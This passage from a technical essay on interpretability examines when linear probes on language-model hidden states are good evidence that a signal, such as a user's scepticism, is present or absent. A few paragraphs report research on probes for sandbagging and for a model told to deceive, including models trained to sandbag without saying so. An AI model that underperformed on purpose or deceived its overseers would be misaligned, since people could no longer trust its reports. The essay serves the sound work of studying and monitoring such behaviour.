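XOR shows that a network could use a signal that a linear probe cannot find. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found trained networks that do this. These were gated recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a single hidden state. They had to read up to nine random tokens, each one of 30 symbols, and then repeat them. Networks with only 48 and 64 entries in the hidden state repeated 95% and 97% of the sequences without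 a mistake, respectively. The hidden state is the only link between reading and repeating, so it must contain the sequence.

Csordás and colleagues first looked for a linear code in which each position in the sequence has its own set of directions. They trained a search for those directions, then replaced the part of the hidden state that belonged to certain positions with the same part from another sequence. They checked whether the network repeated the corresponding mixture of the two sequences, which it did 0% of the time in both networks. A search for directions that store pairs of neighbouring tokens succeeded 1% of the time.

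The networks turned out to store position as size. A token has the same direction wherever it occurs, and its vector gets smaller the later it comes. Take two tokens, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and let the first token in a sequence have scale 1 and the second have scale 0.4. The sequence "ab" becomes a + 0.4b = (1, 0.4). The four possible sequences are

bb = (0, 1.4), ba = (0.4, 1), ab = (1, 0.4), aa = (1.4, 0)

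These four points lie on one straight line in this order. Along the line, the first token is b, b, a, a, so a single cut in the middle identifies it, but the second token is b, a, b, a, which no single cut can identify. The network instead decodes the tokens one at a time. It outputs the token that dominates the hidden state, then subtracts it, which leaves the next token as the largest part of what remains. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

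An intervention tested whether the networks rely on this code. It swapped one token for another by adding the difference between the two tokens' vectors, scaled for the token's position. The network then repeated the altered sequence correctly 83% of the time with 48 entries and 87% with 64. With fixed rather than learned scaling parameters, the success rate was only 21%.

They also trained a linear probe, which recovered 1% of the sequences from each network, and an ordinary nonlinear probe, which recovered 2% and 4%. A probe that peels the layers in order recovered 92% and 97%. A sequence counts as recovered only if every token is right, so the linear probe may still have identified some tokens. But anyone relying on the linear probe alone would have concluded that the networks had not stored the sequences, even though they repeat them almost perfectly.

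The linear probe does work on networks of this size when the code is linear. Csordás and colleagues trained other networks that did not receive their own previous outputs as input, which prevents peeling. With 64 entries, a linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences from these networks.

### How far this carries to language models

The onion code appeared only in small networks. Networks whose hidden states had 512 and 1,024 entries gave each position its own directions, and linear interventions succeeded 91% and 100% of the time. Hidden states in a large language model have thousands of entries, but they also hold far more features. Csordás and colleagues therefore think similar codes could arise in transformers, though they did not test any. An onion code also suits information that a network always retrieves in the same order, and a model has no such reason to store a user's scepticism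 this way.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the design of transformers favours linear codes. The output stage is linear, and so is the path attention heads use to copy information between tokens. Any feature a model reads through a linear map must lie in the directions that map responds to. But their theorem covers only features that are linearly decodable by definition, so it cannot show that scepticism is one of them. Each layer also contains a nonlinear block, which could read an XOR code as the two neurons did.

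Saurez and colleagues also give an example of a transformer using a code that a linear probe mostly misses. They trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, replacing its linear output stage with a nonlinear one. In one run it answered about 95% of problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In other runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. Ordinary language models have a linear output stage, so a linear probe can fail on them in this way only for information that they use at an intermediate step.

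Researchers have found circles in full-size language models as well. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as which day comes two days after Monday, or which month comes four months after January. Both models place the seven days in order around a circle, with day number α at

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

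and do the same with the twelve months. To test whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues moved a hidden state to the point for another day and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying in the entire hidden state from a prompt with the other day.

A linear probe can read some information from a circular code but not all of it. The circle lies in a flat plane, which is why Engels and colleagues still call it linear in one sense, and a straight line in that plane can separate any one day of the week from the other six. But suppose a probe has to distinguish even-numbered months, such as February and April, from odd-numbered ones. Each group is spread evenly around the circle, so both have their average at the centre. If the model encoded the month only in this circle, no linear probe could beat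 a constant guess, even though the circle would identify the month exactly.

Lee and colleagues list other exceptions in their survey. Several models arrange numbers in a spiral when they do addition. Other studies found no good linear map from the hidden state for a company to the one for its chief executive, even though the models had learned the facts.

The survey also lists many features for which researchers have found linear codes, including sentiment, truthfulness, sycophancy and persuasion. One study found a linear code for liberal and conservative perspectives in a Mistral 7B model. A user's doubt about climate science has more in common with these features than with weekdays or numbers. If Mistral has a usable representation of the doubt, that representation is therefore probably linear, so a failed linear probe is some evidence that Mistral has no such representation. The strength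 of this evidence depends on whether the probe would have found a linear code if one existed.

### Comparing probes with performance and steering

Cheon also compares models by their probe scores and treats a lower score as a sign that the model lacks an ability. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such comparisons work for grammar, using 32 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. The researchers trained three kinds of probe to recover a sentence's parse tree, which shows which words depend on which. One kind learns a linear map of the hidden states that makes the distance between two words match the number of steps between them in the tree. They then tested the models on 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

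None of the three probes significantly predicted which models did better overall. The probe based on distances accounted for about 5% of the variation (p = .117). Of the 13 grammatical phenomena, two of the probes significantly predicted performance on only one, the agreement between words such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to, and the third probe predicted none. Agarwal and colleagues suspect this relation is spurious, because a control probe trained on word similarity instead of grammar also predicted performance on one of the phenomena.

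They also looked at four of the hardest sets, where one link in the tree seemed especially relevant to choosing the right sentence. On three of these sets, the probe (on that link) and the model (on the sentence) were both right or both wrong in only 40–60% of cases for most models, compared with the 50% agreement expected from two unrelated coin tosses.

This is weaker evidence than the onion code, because the models may not need the full tree to choose between two sentences, and Agarwal and colleagues did not alter hidden states to test what the models use. They could also have missed a modest relation with 32 models. But if probe scores rank 32 models so poorly, there is little reason to trust a ranking of three.

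*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared what one can read from a model's hidden states with what one can make the model do by changing them. The study covered 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six models. For each task, Nadaf averaged the hidden states for 15 prompts with worked examples, subtracted the average for 15 prompts without examples, and called the difference a function vector. Adding this vector to the hidden state of a prompt without examples often makes the model perform the task.

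Nadaf read the hidden states with the logit lens, which applies the model's output stage to an earlier layer, and checked whether the correct answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. The lens counted as successful if the correct answer was in the top ten for more than 10% of the examples, and steering counted as successful if more than 10% of the steered answers were correct. Steering succeeded but the lens failed at every layer in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model. On the capitals task in the base Llama-3.1-8B model, for example, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the lens never rose above 5.6%.

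The logit lens is a stricter test than a linear probe because it isn't trained to find the answer. It can miss information that lies in directions the output stage does not use. Nadaf therefore also trained a nonlinear probe, which recovered the answers in five of the ten cases. Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B had seemed to lack the first letter of a word because the lens scored only 8.1%, but the nonlinear probe scored 91.2%. In the other five cases, neither method found the answer.

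In those five cases, the lens and the probes examined hidden states from runs without steering, while the function vector adds information from 15 worked examples. The unsteered states may have lacked something that the vector supplied, such as which task to perform. The five cases therefore don't necessarily show that the model can use information that no probe can find.

The two success rates also measure different things. A steered run counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, whereas the lens test checked only for the answer's first token in the next position. When Nadaf applied the lens to the steered runs on the capitals task in Llama, it still recovered at most 7.8% of the answers. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual next-token scores, so many of the correct answers probably came a token or two later.

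## When is a failed probe good evidence that the signal is absent?

A linear probe can also miss a signal that the model encodes linearly. The researcher may have too few examples, read the wrong layer or token, leave the hidden states badly scaled, or choose labels that don't match the variable the model uses. A failed probe is good evidence that the signal is absent only if the probe would probably have detected it had it been present.

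### Too few examples

The effect of sample size is easiest to calculate for a nearest-mean probe. This probe averages the training examples with the signal, averages those without it, and assigns each new hidden state to the closer average. Suppose a hidden state has p entries, each with independent noise of variance 1, and the signal shifts the true average by a distance δ. A probe that used the true averages would be right with probability Φ(δ/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For δ = 5 this is Φ(2.5), or 99.4%.

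A real probe has to estimate the averages from n training examples, half of them with the signal. Each entry of the difference between the two averages then has an error with variance 4/n. Over all p entries, the squared length of the estimated difference is about δ² + 4p/n instead of δ². The extra length points in random directions, and it lowers the expected accuracy to about

Φ( δ² / (2√(δ² + 4p/n)) )

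Mistral-7B's hidden states have p = 4,096 entries. The confidence intervals in Cheon's study imply 50 examples, which leaves n = 40 for training in each round of five-fold cross-validation. This makes 4p/n about 410, far more than δ² = 25 when δ = 5. The expected accuracy is then 73%, close to Mistral's 72%, although an ideal linear reader would be right 99.4% of the time.

| Separation δ | Ideal linear reader | 40 training examples | 400 | 4,000 |
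|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 54% | 62% | 76% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 73% | 94% | 99% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A difference between two models' probe scores may still reflect a real difference in signal strength. If one model separated sceptical from neutral prompts by 10 and another by 5, probes trained on 40 examples would score about 99% and 73%. The first model's signal would be twice as strong, but an ideal linear probe would detect both almost without error.

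The calculation shows that a small sample could produce a score like Mistral's, but it doesn't show that this is what happened. The entries of real hidden states are correlated, so most of the noise lies along far fewer than 4,096 directions. With 100 independent directions, the same signal and 40 examples would give a score of 98%. Cheon's perfect scores for Llama and Qwen also show that 40 examples can be enough.

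Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, treat a probe as a statistical test and ask how strong a signal has to be for the test to detect it. They score probes by AUROC, which is based on ranking pairs of examples. If there is no signal, the AUROC on held-out data varies around 0.5 with variance

(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of test examples with and without the signal. For 25 of each, the standard deviation is 0.082. A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time will then detect a signal four times in five only if the probe's true AUROC is at least 0.71. Cross-validation makes the score more variable, and Hai and Li multiply the standard deviation by 1.4 to allow for this, which raises the requirement to 0.79. With 1,000 examples it would be 0.56. A study with 50 examples can therefore easily miss a weak signal.

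The signal may also be present in only some of the examples. Hai and Li tested six models on sentences that differed in a demographic word, such as "man" or "woman". When every sentence contained such a word, linear probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 for all four kinds of word in all six models. When only 30% of the sentences did and the rest had random labels, the scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. Even a perfect detector would reach only about 0.755. It would correctly rank the 51% of random pairs in which at least one sentence contains the word and rank the other 49% at chance, which gives an AUROC of 0.51 + 0.49/2.

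Similarly, a model might register only some sceptical remarks. If Mistral clearly encoded the user's doubt in 44% of the sceptical prompts and not at all in the others, a probe could reach at most 72% accuracy on a balanced set. It would then be wrong to say either that Mistral represents scepticism or that it doesn't, and an average score would hide this.

General formulas for a sufficient sample size are of little help. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a worst-case bound to estimate that a probe on hidden states with 4,096 entries needs about 40,000 training examples to come within five percentage points of the best possible probe. But the paper undercounts the possible probes. If each of 4,097 weights can take 2³² values, there are (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷ possible probes, not 2³² × 4,097. The corrected bound is about 73 million examples, far more than probes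 need in practice. A researcher learns more by testing the probe on a signal of known strength.

### The wrong layer or token

Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. A probe that reads a token before the sceptical remark must therefore fail, even if the model understands the remark. A probe on a later token can also fail if the model retrieves the information only when a task requires it.

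A probe can fail because it was given the hidden state of the wrong token, and this error can be hard to notice. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes probes meant to find the step where a model's reasoning goes wrong. On the smaller of two models, no single probe located that step better than a simple rule based on length. However, for about half of the reasoning traces, the hidden state stored for the final step came from a token in an earlier step. The test was not repeated with corrected positions, and the paper states that the hidden states may still contain the information.

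The choice of layer also matters. Hai and Li probed every layer of two small models, GPT-2 Small and BERT, using the data in which 30% of sentences carried the signal. The last layer was never the best, and the best layer's AUROC was 0.009 to 0.060 higher. In five of the eight combinations of model and signal, the best layer was the first or second, probably because the signals were single words. A model may need more layers to work out a user's attitude.

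Cheon's best probes were at layer 12 of 32 in Llama, layer 5 of 28 in Qwen and layer 16 of 32 in Mistral, so a comparison at one fixed depth would have favoured some models over others. Cheon probed every layer, so a poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain Mistral's low score. The token position could still explain the score, but Cheon does not report it.

### Entries on very different scales

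Some entries of a hidden state can vary far more than others, and a probe may then give too much weight to the wrong ones. For example, a hidden state might have two entries. The first carries the signal, with class averages that differ by 5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The second carries no signal and has a standard deviation of 100. With 40 training examples, the class averages of the second entry will typically differ by about 32 by chance.

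A nearest-mean probe gives this accidental difference more weight than the real one, so its accuracy is about 50%. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation first raises the accuracy to about 99%. An RBF-SVM has the same weakness because it compares examples by distance, which depends mostly on the largest entries. Logistic regression can learn to ignore a large, irrelevant entry. But researchers usually penalise large weights to prevent overfitting, and the probe needs a large weight to use a signal in an entry with small values.

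Rescaling each entry does not fully solve the problem, because the largest variation may lie along a combination of entries. Hai and Li rescaled their data, then tried to predict a probe's success without labels from how strongly the hidden states varied along their main direction. The prediction failed on real models because directions unrelated to the signal varied the most. Cheon does not report whether the probes or the RBF-SVM received rescaled inputs.

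### The wrong variable

The first linear probes on Othello-GPT failed because their labels for the board did not match the way the model encoded it. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty in *Emergent World Representations*. Their linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer. Nonlinear probes were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer, so they concluded that the model encoded the board, but not in a simple linear form.

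Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the same model but relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, the best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

The old labels failed because the turn changes after every move. If the model encodes a disc as +1 when it is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours", a black disc is +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Over a whole game, the values for black discs and for white discs both average about zero. By the theorem on equal averages, no linear probe can then beat a constant guess about colour. Colour is the XOR of whether the disc is "mine" and whose turn it is. A probe trained only on positions with black to move would have worked with either set of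 labels.

Despite scoring 75%, the linear probes had found hardly any information about colour, which the model encoded almost perfectly. On average about half of the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 75%. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy as early as the first layer.

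Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses the new variable. They added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the hidden states to flip one disc, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Adding the direction reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

Mistral might also encode something close to scepticism that does not match Cheon's labels, such as whether the user's claim is false. One of Cheon's two main types of question presents a common myth as the user's own claim, even when the user signal is neutral. Cheon does not say which questions the probes used. If they included this type, some prompts labelled "neutral" came from users who were rejecting the science. The label would then record whether Cheon had added a sceptical remark, and a model that tracks the user's overall position might not separate the two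 groups well. The probes scored perfectly on Llama and Qwen, so the labels matched something those two models encode linearly.

### Why a nonlinear probe does not settle the matter

A nonlinear probe could find a signal that a linear one misses, as one did in Othello-GPT. Cheon's RBF-SVM scored 46% on Mistral, below the linear probe, which Cheon took as a sign that the RBF-SVM was fitting noise and that there was no hidden structure. But nonlinear probes often do worse than linear ones on small samples even when the signal is there.

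Hai and Li put a signal into each of 72 settings, with 300 examples per setting, and tested whether linear probes, RBF-SVMs and small neural networks could detect it. The linear probes detected it in 69 settings, the neural networks in 53 and the RBF-SVMs in 46. The RBF-SVMs missed at least 23 signals that a linear probe found, even though they had six times as many examples as Cheon had. A nonlinear probe can represent many more patterns, so it needs more data to find the right one.

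With enough data, the opposite problem arises because a powerful probe can learn a task that has little to do with how the model organises its information. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed a check for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag.

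| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on meaningless tags. The two probes do about equally well on the real task, but the neural network does almost as well on the meaningless tags. Its success on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech.

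A control task has to match the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the labels depended partly on a hidden state's position in the chain of reasoning, so the study shuffled labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For a scepticism probe, a researcher could give each question a random label to test whether the probe was memorising questions.

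However, good performance on random labels isn't always due to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that the hidden states may already contain the information the control task requires. For example, they usually identify the word, and a random tag depends only on the word. This problem is general for text models because, by the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, different prompts give different hidden states, so a sufficiently powerful probe could learn any labelling of the prompts.

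Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that interventions, which test what the model does with the information, do not avoid the problem if researchers allow arbitrary nonlinear maps. In the method they study, a researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might follow and trains an invertible map from hidden states to the algorithm's variables. The researcher then replaces one variable with its value from another input, maps the result back into hidden states, and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would.

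If the map can be any invertible function, a perfect map provably exists between any algorithm and any network that meets a few conditions, mainly that different inputs give different hidden states, every output can be reached from every layer, and the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues tested maps on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Nonlinear maps matched an algorithm for this task with 100% accuracy even in language models with random weights, which had not learned the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

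Researchers who consider only linear codes may miss a signal that the model uses, but if they allow every code, they will find the signal even in a network that cannot do the task. The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, and Sutter and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that the map works on new inputs. A nonlinear probe of limited size can therefore still be informative if researchers also run it on an untrained network. In Othello-GPT, nonlinear probes misclassified 1.7% of squares in the trained model and about 25% in an untrained one. Researchers would need to make the same comparison if a nonlinear probe succeeded on Mistral.

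### How much a failed probe should change one's mind

Yetman gives negative results more weight. He agrees that one probe's failure is poor evidence of absence, and compares the probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but the child's failure does not show that an adult would fail. If every probe researchers try fails, however, he considers this strong but defeasible evidence that the information is missing. For text models, the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues rules out the possibility that the information is missing altogether, so Yetman's claim is more plausible if it is limited to information in a form the model could use.

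Bayes' rule shows when this is right. In terms of odds, it says

odds of absence after the failure = odds before × P(failure if absent) / P(failure if encoded)

Suppose the signal is equally likely to be encoded or absent, and a probe correctly finds nothing 95% of the time when it is absent. If the probe would also miss an encoded signal 60% of the time, a failed probe moves the odds of absence to 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6 to 1. That is a probability of 61%, only slightly above the initial 50%. If the probe would miss an encoded signal only 5% of the time, the odds move to 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1, a probability of 95%.

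Several weak probes can add up to strong evidence if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose five independent probes each have a 60% chance of missing the signal when it is present. If all five fail, even odds become more than 10 to 1 that the signal is absent. But five probes trained on the same 40 examples at the same token are not independent. If the token is wrong, they will all fail, so the fifth failure adds almost nothing to the first. Yetman's argument therefore works best when researchers vary the data, layers, token positions and labels as well as the type of probe.

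The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Other experiments have shown that Mistral-7B responds to a user's stated opinion, so a researcher might begin with odds of 4 to 1 that it also encodes scepticism in a usable form. After a failed probe with a 60% miss rate, the odds would still be about 2.5 to 1 that the signal is encoded. If the miss rate were 5%, the odds would be almost 5 to 1 against.

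These numbers apply to a probe that finds nothing, not to one that scores 72%. On its own, that score favours a weak or hard-to-read signal over no signal, because guessing would rarely produce it and a small sample with a real signal easily could.

### A failed probe with a positive control

The miss rate therefore matters most, and a failed probe does not reveal it. Researchers can estimate it with a positive control, by running the same probe on a signal they know is there. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) did this in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, a study of model compression. They converted Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, into a version in which most weights can take only three values. The compressed model then answered "A" to 98.6% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. It might have lost the knowledge, or kept it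 and lost the ability to choose the right letter.

Malik and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the correct letter from the final layer's hidden states, using 8,000 questions for training and 14,042 for testing. The probe scored 43.8% on the original model, where random guessing gives 25%. It scored 26.7% on the compressed model and 26.2% after that model underwent supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. Malik and colleagues also tested the same kind of probe on artificial data. It scored 100% when they had planted the answer in linear form and about 25% when they had not.

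With so many test questions, the standard error is only about 0.4 percentage points, so 26.2% looks slightly better than guessing, but the probe could have gained much of that excess just by learning which letter is most often correct. Before the fine-tuning, the compressed model almost always answered "A" and scored only 23.0%, so at least one other letter must be correct on nearly 26% of the questions.

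The original model is the more useful of the two controls. A planted signal that gives 100% accuracy is easy to find, so it mainly shows that the software works. The probe's success on the original model shows that it can find this kind of knowledge at its natural strength, with the same questions, layer and number of examples. Malik and colleagues also found that the compressed model's hidden states varied along about as many directions as the original's. Compression had therefore not made all the hidden states alike, so that cannot be why the probe failed.

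The result is good evidence that the final layer no longer encodes the answers linearly. It is weaker evidence that the compressed model has lost the knowledge, because the information could survive in a middle layer or in a nonlinear form. A probe on the final layer also partly measures the same thing as the model's answers. The original model answered correctly 44.7% of the time and the compressed model 24.3% after the fine-tuning, both close to the probe's scores.

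In Cheon's study, the results for Llama and Qwen are a partial positive control. They show that the prompts, labels and 50 examples are enough for the probe to detect a strong signal in those models, but not how often it would miss a weaker signal in Mistral, whose hidden states may be noisier or on a different scale.

A researcher could measure the probe's miss rate in Mistral itself by taking hidden states from 50 neutral prompts, adding a fixed vector to half of them, and training the probe exactly as before. Repeating this with vectors of different lengths and directions would give the miss rate for each strength of signal. A second control could use a naturally occurring signal. Mistral is known to use a user's stated opinion about the answer to a question, so a probe for that opinion should succeed with the same number of examples and the same token position. If it also scored only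 72%, Mistral's low score for scepticism could be due to the probe's limitations and would be weak evidence that the model lacks the signal.

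## Does a successful probe show that a robust model understood the signal?

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't understand the signal, just as it can fail on a signal that the model uses. Cheon calls Llama's and Qwen's robustness "active" partly because linear probes separated strongly sceptical from neutral prompts without error. But the probes may have detected the words of the sceptical remark rather than the user's attitude. Even if the hidden states represent the attitude, the models may not use that information when they answer.

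### Sceptical words and sceptical users

Suppose every sceptical prompt contains "overblown", "hoax" or "exaggerated", and no neutral prompt does. A program that searches for these three words will score 100%. A linear probe can work in the same way. Before the first layer, each token's hidden state is its embedding e, which is the same vector wherever the token occurs. If a probe takes the average over a prompt of T tokens, its total is

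w·h + b = (w·e₁ + w·e₂ + … + w·e_T)/T + b

This probe is a word counter, because each token adds a fixed score regardless of the words around it. It gives the same result for "the sceptics are right and the scientists are wrong" and "the scientists are right and the sceptics are wrong", because they contain the same words. Later layers take word order into account, but information about single words can persist because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives.

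Two papers at ICML 2026 measured how much probes depend on such cues. *The Illusion of Intent* tested probes for malicious intent after removing the most predictive words from the prompts. In several language models, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10.

A score that far below 0.5 means the probe usually ranked the harmless prompt above the malicious one, so reversing its output would give an AUROC above 0.90. The hidden states therefore still separated the two groups, perhaps by intent or by some trace of the deletions. The drop shows that the probe relied on vocabulary, but not that the models did not encode intent.

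*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examined probes for bias, sycophancy and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points. On models trained to show a behaviour without mentioning it, the probes scored 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. The extra training may have changed the models in other ways, so the missing words may not account for the whole gap.

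Probes can also rely on sentence patterns, as Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security*. Their probes for malicious prompts were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but a classifier that only counted words and short word sequences usually exceeded 95%. They then had a language model replace the harmful content and keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe classified only 20.6% of the harmless rewrites of one dataset as harmless, compared with 96.0% after paraphrasing broke up the sentence pattern. The probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

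Researchers can check for these shortcuts by training a classifier on the text alone. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), such a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.90 for toxic language and 0.98 for attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. It did worse on sentiment, where negation can reverse a word's meaning, as in "not bad".

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) made the same comparison for a different judgment, whether a person or an AI had written a German text. For short chat messages, probes on the language models typically reached the equivalent of an AUROC of 0.83. A probe on the average embedding, before any processing by the network, reached 0.85, and a classifier on word frequencies reached 0.89. The cues also depended on the kind of text. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, probes trained on newspaper articles ranked the chat messages slightly worse than chance.

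Cheon's prompts may have the same problem. Cheon kept the question fixed and inserted the user's attitude as a remark, so a probe could use any distinctive wording in the remark as a cue. If the same remark appears with several questions, a probe tested on a held-out question may already have seen the remark in training. Cheon reports no classifier trained on the words alone, so we can't tell how much of the perfect scores could be explained by wording.

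However, a word count does not fully explain the results. All three models received the same remarks, so a word counter would do equally well on each, yet no probe on Mistral scored above 72%. If the probes used the last token, information about the remark had to reach it through attention, and the models may differ in how much of it gets there. The perfect scores would then show that Llama and Qwen carry information about the remark to the place where the answer begins, which they could do without a concept of the user's doubt.

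### Signals that do not reach the answer

Even a probe that detects the right concept in the input may miss what the answer depends on. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic scene of domestic violence and the model refuses. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests scores the prompt 0.998, while one trained to predict unsafe replies scores it 0.069. Both are right, because the request is harmful and the reply is safe. Among harmful requests alone, the second kind of probe separated those that led to unsafe replies from the rest with an AUROC of 0.973, so the hidden states contained information about the coming reply beyond whether the request was harmful. Cheon's probes predict only which kind of prompt the model received.

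Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a way to test whether a model uses a decodable property. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property and removed the directions it relied on from the hidden states. They repeated this until a new linear classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. If the model needs the property, its performance should drop. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows results for the last layer of BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides.

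| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction before removal | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

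Removing part-of-speech information made BERT worse at predicting words, but removing phrase boundaries did not, even though a probe could find them. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much removing the property hurt word prediction, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

In these tests, BERT was given the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and the method does not remove nonlinearly encoded information. A null result therefore applies only to the layer, task and type of encoding tested.

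More recent studies use a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature has a direction d and a strength f, so a researcher can remove it by subtracting f·d from the hidden state.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) applied this to Gemma-2-9B as it judged statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely their directions matched a truth probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high mainly for matching the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%.

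On statements that Tiwari and colleagues had held out from the ranking, removing the probe's own features flipped 8.5% of answers, compared with 12.2% for the shared features. The model therefore uses some of what the probe detects, but a probe's weights are a poor guide to which features matter most.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which features raised a toxicity probe's score and which raised the probability of the model's predicted word, and found a sharper separation between the two. In their example, a harassment report quotes an abusive message and continues with "The platform", after which a model may predict a neutral word such as "removed". In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that raised only the probe's score cut its average from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted word. Removing the features that raised only the word's probability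 changed the predicted word every time, but the probe's average score barely fell, to 101.8.

Part of this contrast comes from how the features were selected, since each set excludes those that served both purposes. Removing the shared features lowered the toxicity score to 36.5 and changed the next word in 38% of cases. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's own features changed 25% of the words. Still, the experiment shows that a model can carry a strong, decodable signal through features that hardly affect its next word. If scepticism works this way, the probe will succeed and the answer will stay steady even though the model is not resisting the user.

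Showing that a signal is unused is harder than these examples suggest. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the larger group. Liu tried 29 ways of shifting the hidden states to correct the failures, and none helped, although the same method changed how often the model refused requests.

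When Liu erased the failure signal, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points, whereas erasing random directions had almost no effect. A failure to steer therefore does not prove that a direction is irrelevant. But damage from removing a direction does not prove that the model uses the labelled signal either. In this case, the signal seems to share directions with information that the model needs to answer at all.

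### Weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of evidence in a study of π0.5, a robot-control model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The last column of the table applies these definitions to a user's scepticism.

| Level | What it requires | For a user's scepticism |
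|---|---|---|
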